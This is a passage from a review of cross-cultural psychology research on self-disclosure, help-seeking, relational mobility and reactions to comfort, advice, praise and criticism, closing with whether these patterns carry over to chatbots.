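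The Japanese also scored considerably higher than the Americans on comfort with asking for help, averaging 2.85 against 1.85 on the four-point measure. This is difficult to reconcile with the theory and the opposite of what earlier research would suggest, but Lua and colleagues do not discuss it. The translation or people's habits in answering questionnaires could explain the difference. An error in scoring one country's answers could too, and it would also reverse the link with well-being in that country. Without an explanation for this gap, the survey is weak support for the claim that asking for help makes Japanese people less happy.

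### Knowing that help is available

Perceived support can also comfort people. The daughter may sleep better because she knows her cousin would take her in, even if she never asks him. The evidence for cultural differences in this effect is less consistent.

*Perceived Parental Support and Adolescents' Positive Self-Beliefs and Levels of Distress* covers about 7,000 adolescents in the United States, China, Korea and Japan. Those who felt their parents gave them more emotional support reported less distress. Those who felt they received more advice also reported less distress, but this link was weaker. Neither link differed reliably between the cultural groups. But Wang and Lau (2018) reported in *Ethnicity moderates the benefits of perceived support and emotional expressivity* that perceived support affected reactions to stress differently in Asian Americans and European Americans.

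In the longest study, which looked at physical health, Naqvi, Formagini and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 6,814 American adults aged 45 to 84, including 804 Chinese participants (*Racial/ethnic differences in the associations between social support and cardiovascular morbidity*). None had known heart disease at the start. Over a median of 18 years, 874 had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious cardiovascular event. The risk was about 10% lower for each step up a five-point scale of how able people felt to get advice when they needed it. The researchers found no reliable difference in this link across White, Black, Hispanic and Chinese participants.

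Healthier habits or better circumstances might explain part of the lower risk, although the researchers adjusted for many of them. They found no reliable cultural difference in the benefit, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial one, and suggested weaker protection for Chinese participants than for White participants.

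## How easily relationships can be changed, and why that affects disclosure

Comparisons of Koreans with Americans show that the two groups differ in how readily they confide in friends, but not which features of their surroundings cause the difference. One possible cause is relational mobility, or how freely people in a society can change their relationships. It describes people's surroundings rather than their personalities. An outgoing woman in a village where everyone has known one another since school has few new friends to choose from, while a shy student in a large city has many, even if she never approaches them.

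### What people gain and risk by confiding

Suppose the daughter is considering telling a colleague about the quarrel with her father. If people in her city change friends easily, the colleague may replace her with friends she likes better, so the daughter has to give her a reason to stay. Self-disclosure, or revealing sensitive information about oneself, can do this because it shows trust. It is also a believable sign of commitment, since the colleague could repeat the story if they fell out. If the colleague turns away anyway, the daughter can look for other friends.

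If friendships are fixed, the colleague will probably still be around next year whether or not the daughter confides in her. The daughter then gains less by confiding and risks more, because gossip could spoil her reputation among people she can't replace. Yuki and Schug (2020), in *Psychological consequences of relational mobility*, review research on these incentives and argue that people in societies where relationships are hard to change must take care not to damage those they may be stuck with. Helping a friend also strengthens the bond, so by the same reasoning we would expect people to give more support where friends are free to leave.

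This could explain the puzzling finding that people with an interdependent view of the self confide less. They may be deeply involved in their relationships but have little need to prove it, because the other person is unlikely to leave. They don't have to reason this out, since they may pick up the habits that work for people around them.

### A questionnaire about other people's choices

Most studies measure relational mobility with a 12-item questionnaire that Yuki and others developed in 2007. People usually rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Five items concern meeting people, such as "It is easy for them to meet new people". Seven concern choosing whom to stay with, such as "If they did not like their current groups, they could leave for better ones". Half of the items describe low mobility, for example that people "often have no choice but to stay in groups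 they don't like", so researchers reverse those scores before averaging.

"They" refers to the people around the respondent, such as friends at school, colleagues at work and residents of the same town. Respondents rate these people instead of themselves because a rich, attractive or extraverted person could find new friends almost anywhere, so self-ratings would reflect the respondent's own traits as well as the place. Jordan (2020), in *Measuring Social Ecology*, adds that North Americans describe themselves more flatteringly, which could inflate their scores if they rated their own chances of making friends.

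### Confiding in friends in Japan and the United States

*Relational Mobility Explains Between- and Within-Culture Differences in Self-Disclosure to Close Friends* (Schug, Yuki and Maddux, 2010) surveyed 74 students in northern Japan and 93 in the American Midwest. The students rated how likely they would be to tell their closest friend five things: their biggest secret, their most embarrassing experience, their greatest failure, their greatest worry and the worst thing that had ever happened to them. On a five-point scale, the Americans averaged 4.15 and the Japanese 3.46. The Americans also reported more relational mobility around them (4.41 against 3.79 out of 6).

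In both countries, students who saw more mobility around them were more willing to confide in a friend (correlations of 0.29 in Japan and 0.27 in the United States). In a mediation analysis, being American was associated with more disclosure to a friend (0.28), but after controlling for perceived mobility, this association fell to 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Perceived mobility therefore accounted for about half of the gap. The Americans also felt closer to their friends, but this did not explain why they confided more.

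The students answered the same questions about their closest family member, and those results fit the theory less well. Schug and colleagues had predicted that relational mobility would matter little for family, since people can't exchange their relatives, and the correlations were weak (0.13 and 0.12). But the gap between the countries was slightly larger for family (3.61 against 2.80) than for friends. Something other than relational mobility must make American students more willing to confide in relatives, and it may also contribute to the gap for friends. The daughter's cousin is a relative, so relational mobility may have little to do with whether she rings him.

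Another study was conducted only in Japan, which removes differences of language and nationality. The 94 students also reported how many new friends and acquaintances they had made in recent months. Disclosure to a friend was related to perceived mobility (0.23) and to the number of new acquaintances (0.22), but disclosure to a family member was related to neither.

These students also rated their reasons for confiding, with items such as "Telling others about my problems is a good way to strengthen relationships with others". Students who saw more mobility around them tended to agree more with such statements, and students who agreed more also tended to confide more (0.46). This motive accounted for about two fifths of the link between perceived mobility and disclosure, and about half of that between new acquaintances and disclosure.

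This is direct but modest evidence for the proposed mechanism. One of the two mediation tests narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = .054), and students who already confide a lot may come to believe that confiding strengthens friendships. Schug and colleagues think that a fear of damaging relationships probably affects disclosure alongside the wish to strengthen them, especially where mobility is low, but they did not measure that fear.

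### Thirty-nine societies

Thomson, Yuki and colleagues tested the theory beyond Japan and North America in *Relational mobility predicts social behaviors in 39 countries* (2018). Between 2014 and 2016 they used Facebook advertisements to recruit 16,939 people in 39 societies. Participants completed the scale and answered questions about either their closest friend or their romantic partner. The researchers corrected the scores for some people's tendency to agree with any statement, and set Portugal, which was near the middle, at zero. Mexico (0.36) and Puerto Rico (0.31) scored highest, and Japan (−0.41) and Malaysia (−0.39) lowest. The United States scored 0.18. Most of East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East scored low, while most of Western Europe and Latin America scored high.

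South Korea's score (−0.01) was level with Germany's and far above Japan's. The Korean sample was the only one in which women were a minority, so the result may not hold up. If it does, low relational mobility is a weaker explanation of why Koreans hold back than of why Japanese people do.

People in more mobile societies said they had disclosed more to their closest friend and were more willing to help that friend in a personal crisis. The table shows how much of the variation relational mobility explained statistically, first counting only differences between societies and then counting all differences between people:

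| Reported behaviour | Differences between societies explained | All variation between people explained |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to closest friend | 54% | 2.7% |
| Giving support to closest friend | 23% | 1.5% |
| Disclosure to romantic partner | 26% | 1.6% |
| Giving support to romantic partner | 0% | 0% |

The 54% figure is impressive, but differences between societies made up only about 5% of the variation in disclosure to friends. Relational mobility is therefore a good predictor of how much people in a society confide on average, but not of how much any one person confides. The single question on support was about giving help, so it doesn't show whether people in mobile societies ask for more help.

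Trust and self-esteem should also be more useful where people have to approach strangers and compete for friends. Using figures from other surveys, Thomson and colleagues found that people in more mobile societies had higher self-esteem (a correlation of 0.66 across 25 societies) and more trust in strangers (0.36 across 32). However, they found no reliable link between mobility and the share of people who agreed that most people can be trusted (0.11).

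The researchers trace relational mobility partly to how people's ancestors lived. It was lower in societies that traditionally grew paddy rice, which requires neighbours to coordinate labour and irrigation, and higher in those with more herding. It was also lower where disease, harsh climates and other threats had been more severe. All these findings are correlations, and in some cases causation could run the other way. For instance, people who trust strangers may make a society more mobile.

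### Why Latin America matters

Researchers often divide societies into individualist ones, which value personal autonomy, and collectivist ones, which value belonging to close-knit groups. They usually count both East Asia and Latin America as collectivist, but Japan and Mexico scored at opposite ends of the scale, so collectivist values don't always go with fixed relationships. Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela also scored slightly higher than the United States.

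Across 35 societies, relational mobility correlated only weakly with individualism (0.23), and the correlation was statistically unreliable. It rose to 0.70 when Thomson and colleagues left out Latin America and Hungary, which fitted the general pattern badly. Individualism and mobility therefore go together in much of the world, but a society can value close-knit groups and still leave people free to choose their groups. This makes it questionable to pool Latino Americans with Asian Americans, as Kim and colleagues did in one of their priming experiments.

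Latin America doesn't fit every part of the theory either. Thomson and colleagues describe its people as high in general trust, yet the correlation between mobility and trust in strangers rose from 0.36 to 0.67 without Latin America and Hungary. They also found that relational mobility predicted disclosure, intimacy and trust more consistently than individualism or views of the self did. They advise extreme caution about that comparison because the competing measures overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate.

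### How much depends on the country

Country accounted for about 9% of the variation in people's ratings of relational mobility (an intraclass correlation, or ICC, of 0.09), and the other 91% was between people in the same country. Guessing each person's rating from their country's average would give a typical error only about 5% smaller than guessing from the average of the whole sample.

The country averages are nevertheless very reliable, at 0.98 on a measure where 1 would mean no error. The two figures are compatible because individual differences largely cancel out in a big sample. If n people from each country answer, the reliability of a country's average is:

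n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

The samples averaged about 434 people, which gives 39.1 / 40.0, or 0.98. With one person per country, the formula gives 0.09. Thomson and colleagues can therefore be confident that Mexico scores higher than Japan, but much less confident that a particular Mexican sees more choice around her than a particular Japanese person does. The two countries' averages differ by 0.67 points on the original scale. If individual ratings in both have a standard deviation of 0.65, as they do in Brazil, the Mexican would give the higher rating about 77% of the time. For most pairs of countries, the figure would be much closer to 50%.

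Regional differences do not seem to explain why people in the same country disagree about how easily relationships can be changed. Milfont, Thomson and Yuki (2020), in *Does relational mobility vary across national regions?*, surveyed 7,343 people across all 27 states of Brazil and found that state accounted for less than 1% of the variation in relational mobility (ICC = 0.009). People in states with slightly higher average relational mobility reported more disclosure to close friends, but this result rests on very small differences between states.

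Japan looks similar. Ito and Takagishi (2025), in *Associations Between Individual- and Group-Level Relational Mobility and Big Five Personality*, surveyed 5,048 people in their twenties and thirties in 47 cities. The standard deviation of relational mobility was 0.58 between individuals and 0.07 between city averages. With roughly 107 people per city, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of almost 0.06 between cities, so most of the difference between cities may be noise.

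The questionnaire asks about people's immediate surroundings, which can differ greatly within one city, for example between an office full of newcomers and one that has had the same staff for twenty years. Some of the remaining variation must come from personality and from careless or inconsistent answers.

### New students and settled ones

A person's surroundings can also change quickly. In *The association between self-esteem and happiness*, Sato and Yuki (2014) compared 344 first-year and 193 second-year students at the same Japanese university, about a month into the academic year. The first-years had made an average of 40 new friends and acquaintances in the past month, compared with 15 for the second-years. The first-years also rated the relational mobility around them slightly higher (4.03 against 3.88).

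The researchers expected self-esteem to matter more for happiness among the first-years. When everyone is choosing friends, people who are attractive to strangers do well, and self-esteem partly reflects how attractive people believe they are. Once friendships have settled, the quality of existing relationships should matter more. As predicted, the correlation between self-esteem and life satisfaction was 0.53 among first-years and 0.38 among second-years. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

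Sato and Yuki also describe three earlier studies with the same pattern. Self-esteem was more closely linked to happiness among Americans than among Japanese, and within Japan the link was stronger in regions where people changed jobs more often. In the third study, the link was stronger among people who had just recalled talking with strangers than among those who had recalled talking with family. This study was an experiment, so it provides better evidence of cause, but it changed only what people had in mind, not their real opportunities.

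None of these studies measured disclosure, but they suggest that people of the same nationality behave differently depending on how open their current circle is. A student who confides little in her second year might have confided more in her first, and might confide more again after moving to a new city.

### Do the ratings capture real choice?

The scale measures what people believe about those around them, and evidence on whether these beliefs are accurate is mixed. Societies with higher relational mobility were more accepting of divorce (0.51) and had more people planning to move away within a year (0.53, in 16 countries). But across 27 countries, relational mobility was unrelated to the actual ratio of divorces to marriages (0.04). Among individuals in Ito and Takagishi's survey, ratings were almost unrelated to how many new people they had met in the past month (0.03) or how often they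 had moved (0.00).

Thomson and colleagues reply that movement and choice are different. Their example is a friend who is a naval officer and may be posted to another city at any time. Confiding in him might persuade him to stay if he were free to, but the decision isn't his. Consistent with this, actual moves and numbers of new acquaintances predicted disclosure and trust less well than the ratings did. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves the theory dependent on people's own reports. A stronger test would measure freedom of choice independently, perhaps by recording how often people could have left a group and whether they did.

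The Facebook samples are another weakness. Women made up 86% of the respondents, and every respondent had clicked on an advertisement for a survey about close relationships. Gender and age explained less than 1% of the variation in mobility ratings, so the imbalance probably did not distort the country scores much. But people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually interested in friendship, and only about 17% of people in Japan used Facebook at the time. The researchers also dropped India, Ghana and Nigeria because too few people responded. India would have been especially informative because Indians in the interviews were more positive about asking for help than Japanese people were.

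A more basic objection is that a theory about societies may not apply to individuals. A popular person and an unpopular person in the same town may have quite different choices. Researchers have therefore proposed a personal mobility scale, which asks people about their own opportunities. Jordan compared it with the original scale among 1,698 Americans and 2,224 Japanese people. Scores on the personal scale were more closely related to extraversion, self-esteem and popularity, as expected if it partly measures the person. The average relational mobility of a respondent's state or prefecture also predicted how many new acquaintances they had met, even after Jordan accounted for personal mobility.

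Jordan tentatively concludes that researchers should keep the original scale for measuring social environments. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare societies. But if the aim is to understand why a particular woman doesn't confide in her colleague, her own options may matter at least as much as those of the people around her.

### From disclosure to validation and challenge

These studies measured how much people reveal to friends and how willing they are to help those friends, but not which replies people want after revealing something. The theory can support opposite predictions about whether people would want validation or challenge.

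In a mobile society, the daughter's colleague might validate her feelings and avoid criticism, because a friend who feels judged can leave. The colleague might instead say frankly that the father has a point, because she could find another friend if this one took offence. Where relationships are fixed, she would probably keep her doubts to herself, going by Yuki and Schug's argument about avoiding damage. But a secure friendship may also survive a blunt remark that would end a looser one, and a colleague who must live with the consequences of the quarrel has more reason to speak up.

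Even if one of these predictions is right, it only describes what friends choose to say. A listener may stay silent to protect a friendship even when the speaker would have preferred an honest opinion. To find out what the daughter would rather hear, researchers have to vary the reply and measure how people respond.

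## Which replies help: unasked aid, comfort, advice, praise and criticism

The daughter's cousin could respond to the quarrel by bringing her dinner before she asks for anything, telling her that three days of silence would hurt anyone, suggesting a message to her father, praising her for standing firm, or saying that she is being unfair. Researchers know a fair amount about how people in different cultures receive comfort and advice, less about praise, and very little about a friend's open disagreement.

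### Help that nobody asked for

Mojaverian and Kim's *Interpreting a Helping Hand* studied help that people received, whereas nobody answered the students' letters in the 2007 stress experiment by Taylor and colleagues. Mojaverian's doctoral dissertation, *Helping to Inspire* (2014), describes the paper's two experiments. In one, Asian American and European American students faced a stressful laboratory task alongside someone working with the researchers, who posed as a fellow participant studying mathematics. Some students could ask this person for help. With others, the person stepped in to help before they could ask.

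Asian Americans who received help without asking felt more positive emotions, thought better of their own academic ability and found the task less stressful than those assigned to ask for it. European Americans showed no clear benefit from asking. In the other experiment, students imagined having a problem, such as struggling to cover their expenses, and getting advice from a sister, either on request or unprompted. Asian Americans expected to feel better if the advice came unprompted, while European Americans expected little difference. Mojaverian suggests that unprompted help avoids relational concern and shows that the giver cares. Self-esteem statistically accounted for part of the cultural difference in both experiments, which fits this explanation.

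People may not learn most from the help they like best. In one of the dissertation's new studies, students read about a teaching assistant helping a student. Asian Americans judged the help more favourably when the student hadn't asked for it, while European Americans judged it more favourably when the student had. In the other study, students completed two related tasks, with help available only on the first. Whatever their cultural background, their work on the second task was most creative and complex if they had been able to ask for help on the first. This may be because students who ask for help can choose when to ask and what to ask about.

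Morling, Uchida and Frentrup (2015), in *Social Support in Two Cultures*, asked 52 students at the University of Delaware and 52 at Kyoto University to describe recent everyday occasions when someone had done something for them. The researchers expected Americans to prefer help they had requested and Japanese students to prefer help they had not. The results leaned the other way. Americans reported more positive emotions and a greater sense of control when they had not asked for help. Japanese students felt relatively more competent, more autonomous and closer to the giver when they had asked. But the countries differed significantly only on positive emotions, and the other three differences fell just short (p = .06 to .08).

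Need may explain this surprising result. Students in both countries asked for help more when they needed it more, but the link was much stronger in Japan. On a five-point scale, need was 1.32 points higher when students asked in Kyoto and 0.49 points higher when they asked in Delaware. After Morling and colleagues accounted for need, the difference between countries in how asking related to feelings of autonomy shrank from 0.84 to 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant. They had not planned this analysis, so the result needs testing on new data.

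Two accounts from Kyoto show why need matters when help is unasked. One student, learning to use a laboratory machine, found a graduate student's help partly a hindrance because he would have worked it out himself. Another, who had been hiding a low mood, badly needed someone to step in and felt great relief when a friend noticed and casually asked if everything was all right.

This could reconcile the Kyoto accounts with Mojaverian and Kim's experiments. In the experiments, every student had a difficult task, so unprompted help met an obvious need. In daily life, much unprompted help goes to people who were managing well enough. Paik's *Evaluation of Advice* separates unrequested advice that the person wanted from unrequested advice that the person did not want, but most cross-cultural studies combine the two. The two groups of students may also expect different things from friends, since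 the Kyoto students were Japanese people living in Japan and the experiments involved Asian Americans.

### Why givers hold back

Although unprompted help can be very welcome in East Asia, Japanese students in one study were less likely than European Americans to say they would offer it. In *Solicitation matters*, Hashimoto, Ohashi and Yamaguchi (2022) asked 118 Japanese and 52 European American students whether they would support someone close to them after a very stressful event. If the person did not explicitly ask, 33% of the Japanese students and 88.5% of the Americans said they would. If the person did ask, most students in both groups said they would help, and the difference disappeared.

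The 33% figure probably exaggerates Japanese reluctance. When the question left out whether the person had asked for help, 88% of the same Japanese students said they would give it. Telling students that a friend has not asked may suggest that he wants to be left alone. Men also made up 78% of the Japanese sample but only 29% of the American one, so gender could account for some of the gap. Still, Hashimoto and colleagues found similar hesitation when they had Japanese students recall real events. Nearly three quarters of the students said that the person in distress had not asked for support, and students were less likely to have given it in those cases.

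People may hesitate to offer help that would benefit someone because they don't know how that person will react. Suppose the cousin thinks there is a 60% chance that the daughter would welcome a call, and that an unwelcome call would do twice as much harm as a welcome one would do good. The expected harm (0.4 × 2 = 0.8) is then greater than the expected good (0.6 × 1 = 0.6), so he waits, although she would probably have been glad to hear from him. If she says nothing because she fears burdening him, he may take her silence as a sign that she is coping.

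Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that both sides are trying to avoid rejection, and that this makes sense in lasting, closed relationships. That fits the argument about low relational mobility, although they did not measure mobility. Niiya and Yakin report in *Offering help when not needed or wanted* that people who focus on supporting others are more willing than others to offer help when the need is unclear. Niiya and Yakin advise hesitant givers to worry less about their own image.

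### Comfort and practical help

Comfort seems to be less common in Japan than in the United States. In *Culture and social support provision*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2012) asked people about their social interactions over the past 24 hours. European Americans had given emotion-focused support more often than problem-focused support, while Japanese participants had given problem-focused support more often. In a second study, about a major problem in the life of someone close, European Americans again gave more emotion-focused support, but Japanese participants gave equal amounts of both. Japanese people may therefore give more comfort when something serious happens than their everyday interactions suggest.

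Tanaka, Zheng and Ishii (2023), in *Cultural differences in explicit and implicit support provision and underlying motivations*, also asked about implicit support. They had 208 European Americans and 225 Japanese adults imagine that their closest friend faced a problem like one of their own. Participants rated how likely they were to give four kinds of support, from 0 to 6. These are the averages after adjustment for differences in the problems and friendships:

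| Kind of support | European Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, such as encouragement | 4.20 | 3.07 |
| Practical support, such as suggesting a solution | 3.84 | 3.41 |
| Companionship without discussing the problem | 3.99 | 3.22 |
| Attentiveness, such as caring from a slight distance | 3.15 | 3.84 |

The Japanese participants favoured attentiveness, which lets someone care about a friend without forcing her to talk. They did not favour every kind of implicit support, since the Americans were more willing to keep a friend company without mentioning the problem. Tanaka and colleagues also asked 579 other people about support they had actually given, and drew the same broad conclusion about encouragement, practical help and attentiveness.

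Givers' motives differed too. The Americans put more weight on raising the friend's self-esteem (4.54 versus 3.59) and on feeling close (4.69 versus 3.29). Japanese participants worried more about hurting the friend by raising the problem (4.08 versus 3.19). They also agreed more strongly that they did not know how to react to a friend in trouble (2.69 versus 1.43), and people who felt this way gave less emotional support in both countries. Some of the restraint that looks like a cultural preference may therefore be uncertainty about what to do.

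Chen and colleagues found that the wish to raise a friend's self-esteem was associated with giving support only among European Americans, but Tanaka and colleagues found the association in both the United States and Japan, and for emotional support it was stronger in Japan. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that Americans give more comfort because they care more about a friend's self-esteem and about closeness. These two motives statistically explained most of the difference between the countries. On this view, people in the two countries differ in how strong these motives are, but act on them in similar ways.

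What people give is only indirect evidence of what they want to receive. In Morling and colleagues' study, about 40% of the occasions Americans described involved emotional support, compared with 12% of those from Japan. Yet the Japanese students felt much more autonomous when they received comfort than practical help, while Americans rated the two about equally. New groups of students in both countries then read some of these accounts without knowing where each came from. They expected the Japanese occasions of comfort to feel less stressful than the Japanese occasions of practical help.

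Morling and colleagues tentatively call the unwelcome practical help "officious", meaning it can feel like interference when the person doesn't need it. But in both countries, comfort tended to follow more serious problems, so some of its advantage may come from people needing help more. There were only 26 Japanese accounts of comfort, and the student had asked for it in only six. Comfort may be welcome in Japan despite being less common, but this study can't show how general that is.

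### The order of comfort, questions and advice

Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, tested the order in which a friend gives comfort and advice, with 572 American and 540 Chinese students. Each student read a conversation in which a friend responded to a failed exam or a badly paid part-time job. The advice for each problem stayed the same. In some versions, the friend first offered comfort by acknowledging the student's feelings, treating them as legitimate and encouraging hope. The friend might also explore the problem by asking how the student saw it and helping to identify possible causes. Eleven versions combined these steps in different orders or left some out.

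Students rated the quality of the advice, and their intention to follow it, from 1 to 7:

| Position of the advice | Quality | Intention to follow |
|---|---|---|
| After comfort | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| Before comfort | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| Without comfort | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| After exploring the problem | 5.76 | 5.28 |
| Before exploring the problem | 5.15 | 4.96 |
| Without exploring the problem | 5.21 | 4.82 |

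Advice was better received after comfort than without it. If one student read advice that followed comfort and another read advice without comfort, the first would rate its quality higher about 66% of the time. Exploring the problem raised quality ratings only if it came before the advice. A friend who recommends a solution and then asks what happened may seem to have made up his mind too early.

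Feng's model puts comfort first, questions second and advice last. Students rated this order higher than questions, comfort and then advice, both on quality (5.68 against 5.14) and on their intention to follow the advice (6.11 against 5.64). But Feng's order scored slightly lower on quality than the 5.74 average for all advice that followed comfort. The evidence is therefore stronger for comforting people before advising them than for following one exact sequence.

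Both Americans and Chinese preferred advice that came after comfort and after questions. Americans rated advice with comfort more highly than the Chinese did (5.81 against 5.41), which Feng treats as partial support for the prediction that Americans respond more positively to comfort. The support is weak, because Americans rated all the advice more highly, by an average of 0.47 points, and the gap was no larger when the friend offered comfort. Comfort also did not improve the quality ratings significantly more in one country than in the other. Different habits in using rating scales could also produce such a gap.

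Americans were more willing to follow advice about asking for better pay than advice about a failed exam (5.39 against 4.90), while Chinese students were more willing to follow the exam advice (5.21 against 4.94). An assistant that compared users' reactions to advice on only one of these problems could mistake a difference in how they view exams or money for a difference in how they view advice in general.

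This is the best evidence here on how to combine validation with other kinds of reply. It suggests that the cousin should first say that the silence must hurt, then ask what her father has said about the job, and only then suggest a message. But the students in the experiment only imagined the friend, the problems were fairly mild, and the student in each conversation had made clear she did not know what to do. The daughter has not asked for anything, so her cousin would also have to judge whether she wants advice.

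### How direct advice should be

In *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, 227 Chinese and 248 American students imagined receiving advice from a friend. In both groups, advice was more effective when the friend explained why the suggestion would work and how to carry it out. So the cousin would do better to explain why a short message might calm her father than just to tell her to send one.

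Preferences about wording may differ more. Feng cites Chentsova-Dutton and Vaughn's (2012) comparison of Russian and American advice to argue that advice is an appropriate response to stress in collectivist cultures. People in individualist cultures may worry more that advice makes them look incompetent. Belyaeva-Standen reports in a conference abstract that Americans considered commands, "I advise you" and statements of obligation less polite than indirect suggestions, and tended to avoid them even when speaking Russian. Russian respondents did not mind the direct forms. A sentence that sounds bossy in English may therefore sound helpful in Russian, but judgements of politeness do not show whether direct advice leaves people better off.

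In the summary of a later project, published by Grantome, researchers proposed that people might welcome advice more in Russian and African American cultures, where solving practical problems together is important. They suggested that advice could have drawbacks both where people value independence and where they worry about face and harmony, as in East Asia. These were expectations the researchers planned to test by comparing four groups, not results. If they are right, knowing how individualist or collectivist a culture is would be a poor guide to how welcome advice is there.

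Tavakoli (2013) describes a study in which Canadians asked for less advice than Iranians but felt more pressure from advice they had not asked for. The finding that American students liked unrequested practical help may still be consistent with this, because such help can leave people free to decide for themselves. For example, a parent who brings the daughter groceries puts less pressure on her than one who tells her to apologise.

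Even in close relationships, people may prefer to make their own decisions. In a study of more than 3,500 people in 12 countries, including members of small Indigenous communities in the Amazon, most preferred to rely on their own thinking rather than other people's advice when faced with complicated choices (SciTechDaily). However, participants thought that others in their culture would be more likely to consider friends' advice (Pittwire, 2025). Someone who believes this may give friends more advice than they want. The researchers regard considering advice as the wiser strategy when a choice is uncertain, so deciding alone may not always serve people well.

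### Praise, failure and criticism

Praise is hard to separate from comfort. One Kyoto student in Morling and colleagues' study called her parents when she was exhausted, and felt calmer after they listened and talked about her good points. Praise can comfort someone in Japan, even if Japanese givers say they care less about raising a friend's self-esteem. But we can't tell from one account how much of the relief came from the praise and how much from the listening.

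*Divergent consequences of success and failure in Japan and North America* (Heine et al., 2001) compared how long people persisted at a second task after succeeding or failing at a first. North Americans persisted less after failure than after success, while Japanese participants persisted more. The researchers think the Japanese participants were motivated to improve themselves and took failure as a sign of where they needed more effort. If so, bad news can motivate Japanese people more than good news does.

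When researchers later adapted the experiment for Chile, they found that Chileans, like the Japanese and unlike Americans, were more likely to switch to another task after success than after failure. Relational mobility is high in most of Latin America and low in Japan, so it probably doesn't explain this difference in how people respond to failure. The result is also a reason not to assume that Latin Americans respond like people in the United States just because both can change relationships easily.

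People may also differ in how readily they take in bad news. *Cultural differences in vicarious optimism* (2026) measured how 963 Chinese and American participants learned from good and bad news about the future. Americans favoured better-than-expected news about themselves over worse-than-expected news more strongly than Chinese participants did. Americans also showed this bias for news about other people, whereas Chinese participants did so only when the other person was a friend. The pattern may not extend to personal feedback, because learning that your prospects are worse than expected is different from hearing that you have treated a parent unfairly. If it does extend, praise may influence Americans' beliefs more easily than criticism does.

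The same caution applies to the experiments on failure. A person who tries harder after a poor test result may not have welcomed it, and might still resent a friend who pointed it out. A test also usually has a clear standard, while nobody can score the daughter's judgement of her father. These studies may be more useful for deciding how an assistant should correct someone's homework than how it should question someone's account of a family quarrel.

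Zhu's master's thesis on honest feedback in China and the United States describes conflicting predictions about criticism between friends. Chinese people might avoid criticism to prevent conflict, or they might give it more freely because they feel responsible for the long-term good of those they care about. Americans might hold back to avoid causing unnecessary harm. These predictions concern people's willingness to give feedback, not whether the recipient benefits.

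Willingness to criticise can be hard to observe, because a friend may express doubt indirectly. The cousin might ask her whether the father has had a difficult week, meaning that she should be more patient with him. *Conversing Across Cultures*, by Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues, reports four experiments in which East–West differences in attention to indirect meaning were larger at work than outside it. One listener could therefore hear a tactful remark as a clear warning and another could hear it as small talk, depending partly on the setting. A study that counted only blunt criticism would miss many of the challenges people make.

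There is less evidence on challenge than on comfort. Feng randomly assigned more than 1,100 people in two countries to read advice with or without comfort. None of the studies described here varied whether a friend agreed or disagreed with the participant about a personal conflict and then compared the effects across cultures. The nearest evidence is that both Americans and Chinese in Feng's experiment liked it when a friend asked about the problem before giving advice, but the friend's questions did not dispute the student's account. Little is known about whether the daughter's culture affects how she would take "you are being unfair to him."

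| Part of the reply | Difference found | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested help | Asian Americans responded better to it than to requested help. Japanese students responded somewhat better to requested help, possibly because they needed it more. | Moderate for Asian Americans, with two experiments. Weak for Japan, where the results come from recalled events. |
| Offering help unasked | Japanese students hesitated more than Americans, but were equally willing once asked. | Moderate for reluctance. Weak for its size, because the wording of the question mattered greatly. |
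| Comfort | Japanese people gave less of it than European Americans, but responded well when they received it. | Moderate for giving. Weak for receiving, with few Japanese accounts. |
| Comfort and questions before advice | Americans and Chinese both preferred this order. Americans rated all the advice more highly. | Fairly strong for the shared preference, from a large experiment with imagined conversations. |
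| Direct advice | Americans found direct wording less polite, while Russians did not mind it. Canadians felt more pressure than Iranians from unrequested advice. | Weak, with little evidence on whether the advice helped. |
| Praise and success | North Americans persisted more after success than after failure, and Japanese people less. Americans favoured good news about themselves more than Chinese people did. | Moderate for success and good news. Very weak for praise from a friend. |
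| Failure | Japanese people persisted more after failure than after success, and Chileans showed a similar pattern. | Moderate for performance on tasks. Weak as a guide to personal criticism. |
| Disagreement about a personal conflict | No direct cross-cultural comparison of its effects. | Very weak, with only indirect evidence and conflicting predictions. |

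## Do these differences persist when the listener is a machine?

The worries that keep the daughter from calling her cousin may not apply to an assistant. She can type her story into one at midnight without waking anyone, and it won't mention the quarrel at the next family dinner. Nearly all the research on culture and support concerns human listeners, and how far it applies to assistants depends on why people hold back.

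People in some cultures may confide less in their friends because they want to protect those relationships. If so, they have little reason to hold back from a machine, and the gap between cultures should shrink. It could even reverse, because people who have told their friends less have more left to tell. The gap should also shrink if people in mobile societies confide partly to strengthen friendships, since that motive doesn't apply to an assistant.

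The other possibility is that restraint has become a habit, or part of how people see themselves. Someone who grew up believing she should deal with her own problems may find typing them out for a machine as unnatural as telling a person. If so, the gap should remain.

| Outcome | If people hold back to protect relationships | If restraint is a habit or part of the self |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | People who tell friends little tell a machine much more. | People who tell friends little also tell a machine little. |
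| Comfort felt | Comfort from a machine helps them about as much as it helps anyone else. | Comfort that requires talking about the problem helps them less, whoever gives it. |
| Stress | Asking a machine for help is no more stressful for them than for others. | Asking is stressful in itself, even with nobody to burden. |

Neither result alone would settle the question. If the gap remained, people might be treating the machine as a person whose opinion counts. If it shrank, people in East Asia might like chatbots for reasons unrelated to protecting their friendships.

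### Attitudes to chatbots

Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) asked 675 university students to imagine conversations with a chatbot and with a human, according to their abstract, reproduced in New Savanna's *There is cultural variability in attitudes toward chatbots* (2025). Students of East Asian background expected to enjoy the chatbot more, relative to the human, than students of European background did. They were also less uncomfortable with the idea of someone else bonding with a chatbot. In a second study of 984 adults, Chinese and Japanese people living in East Asia differed in similar ways from people living in the United States.

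Setionago (2025) reports in *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* that, among the East Asian students in the first study, all living in Canada, those born outside the country expected to enjoy the chatbot more than those born there. In Taylor and colleagues' American studies, immigrants tended to seek the least support from other people. Together, these findings look like the reversal that the relationship account allows for, although they come from different samples and questions.

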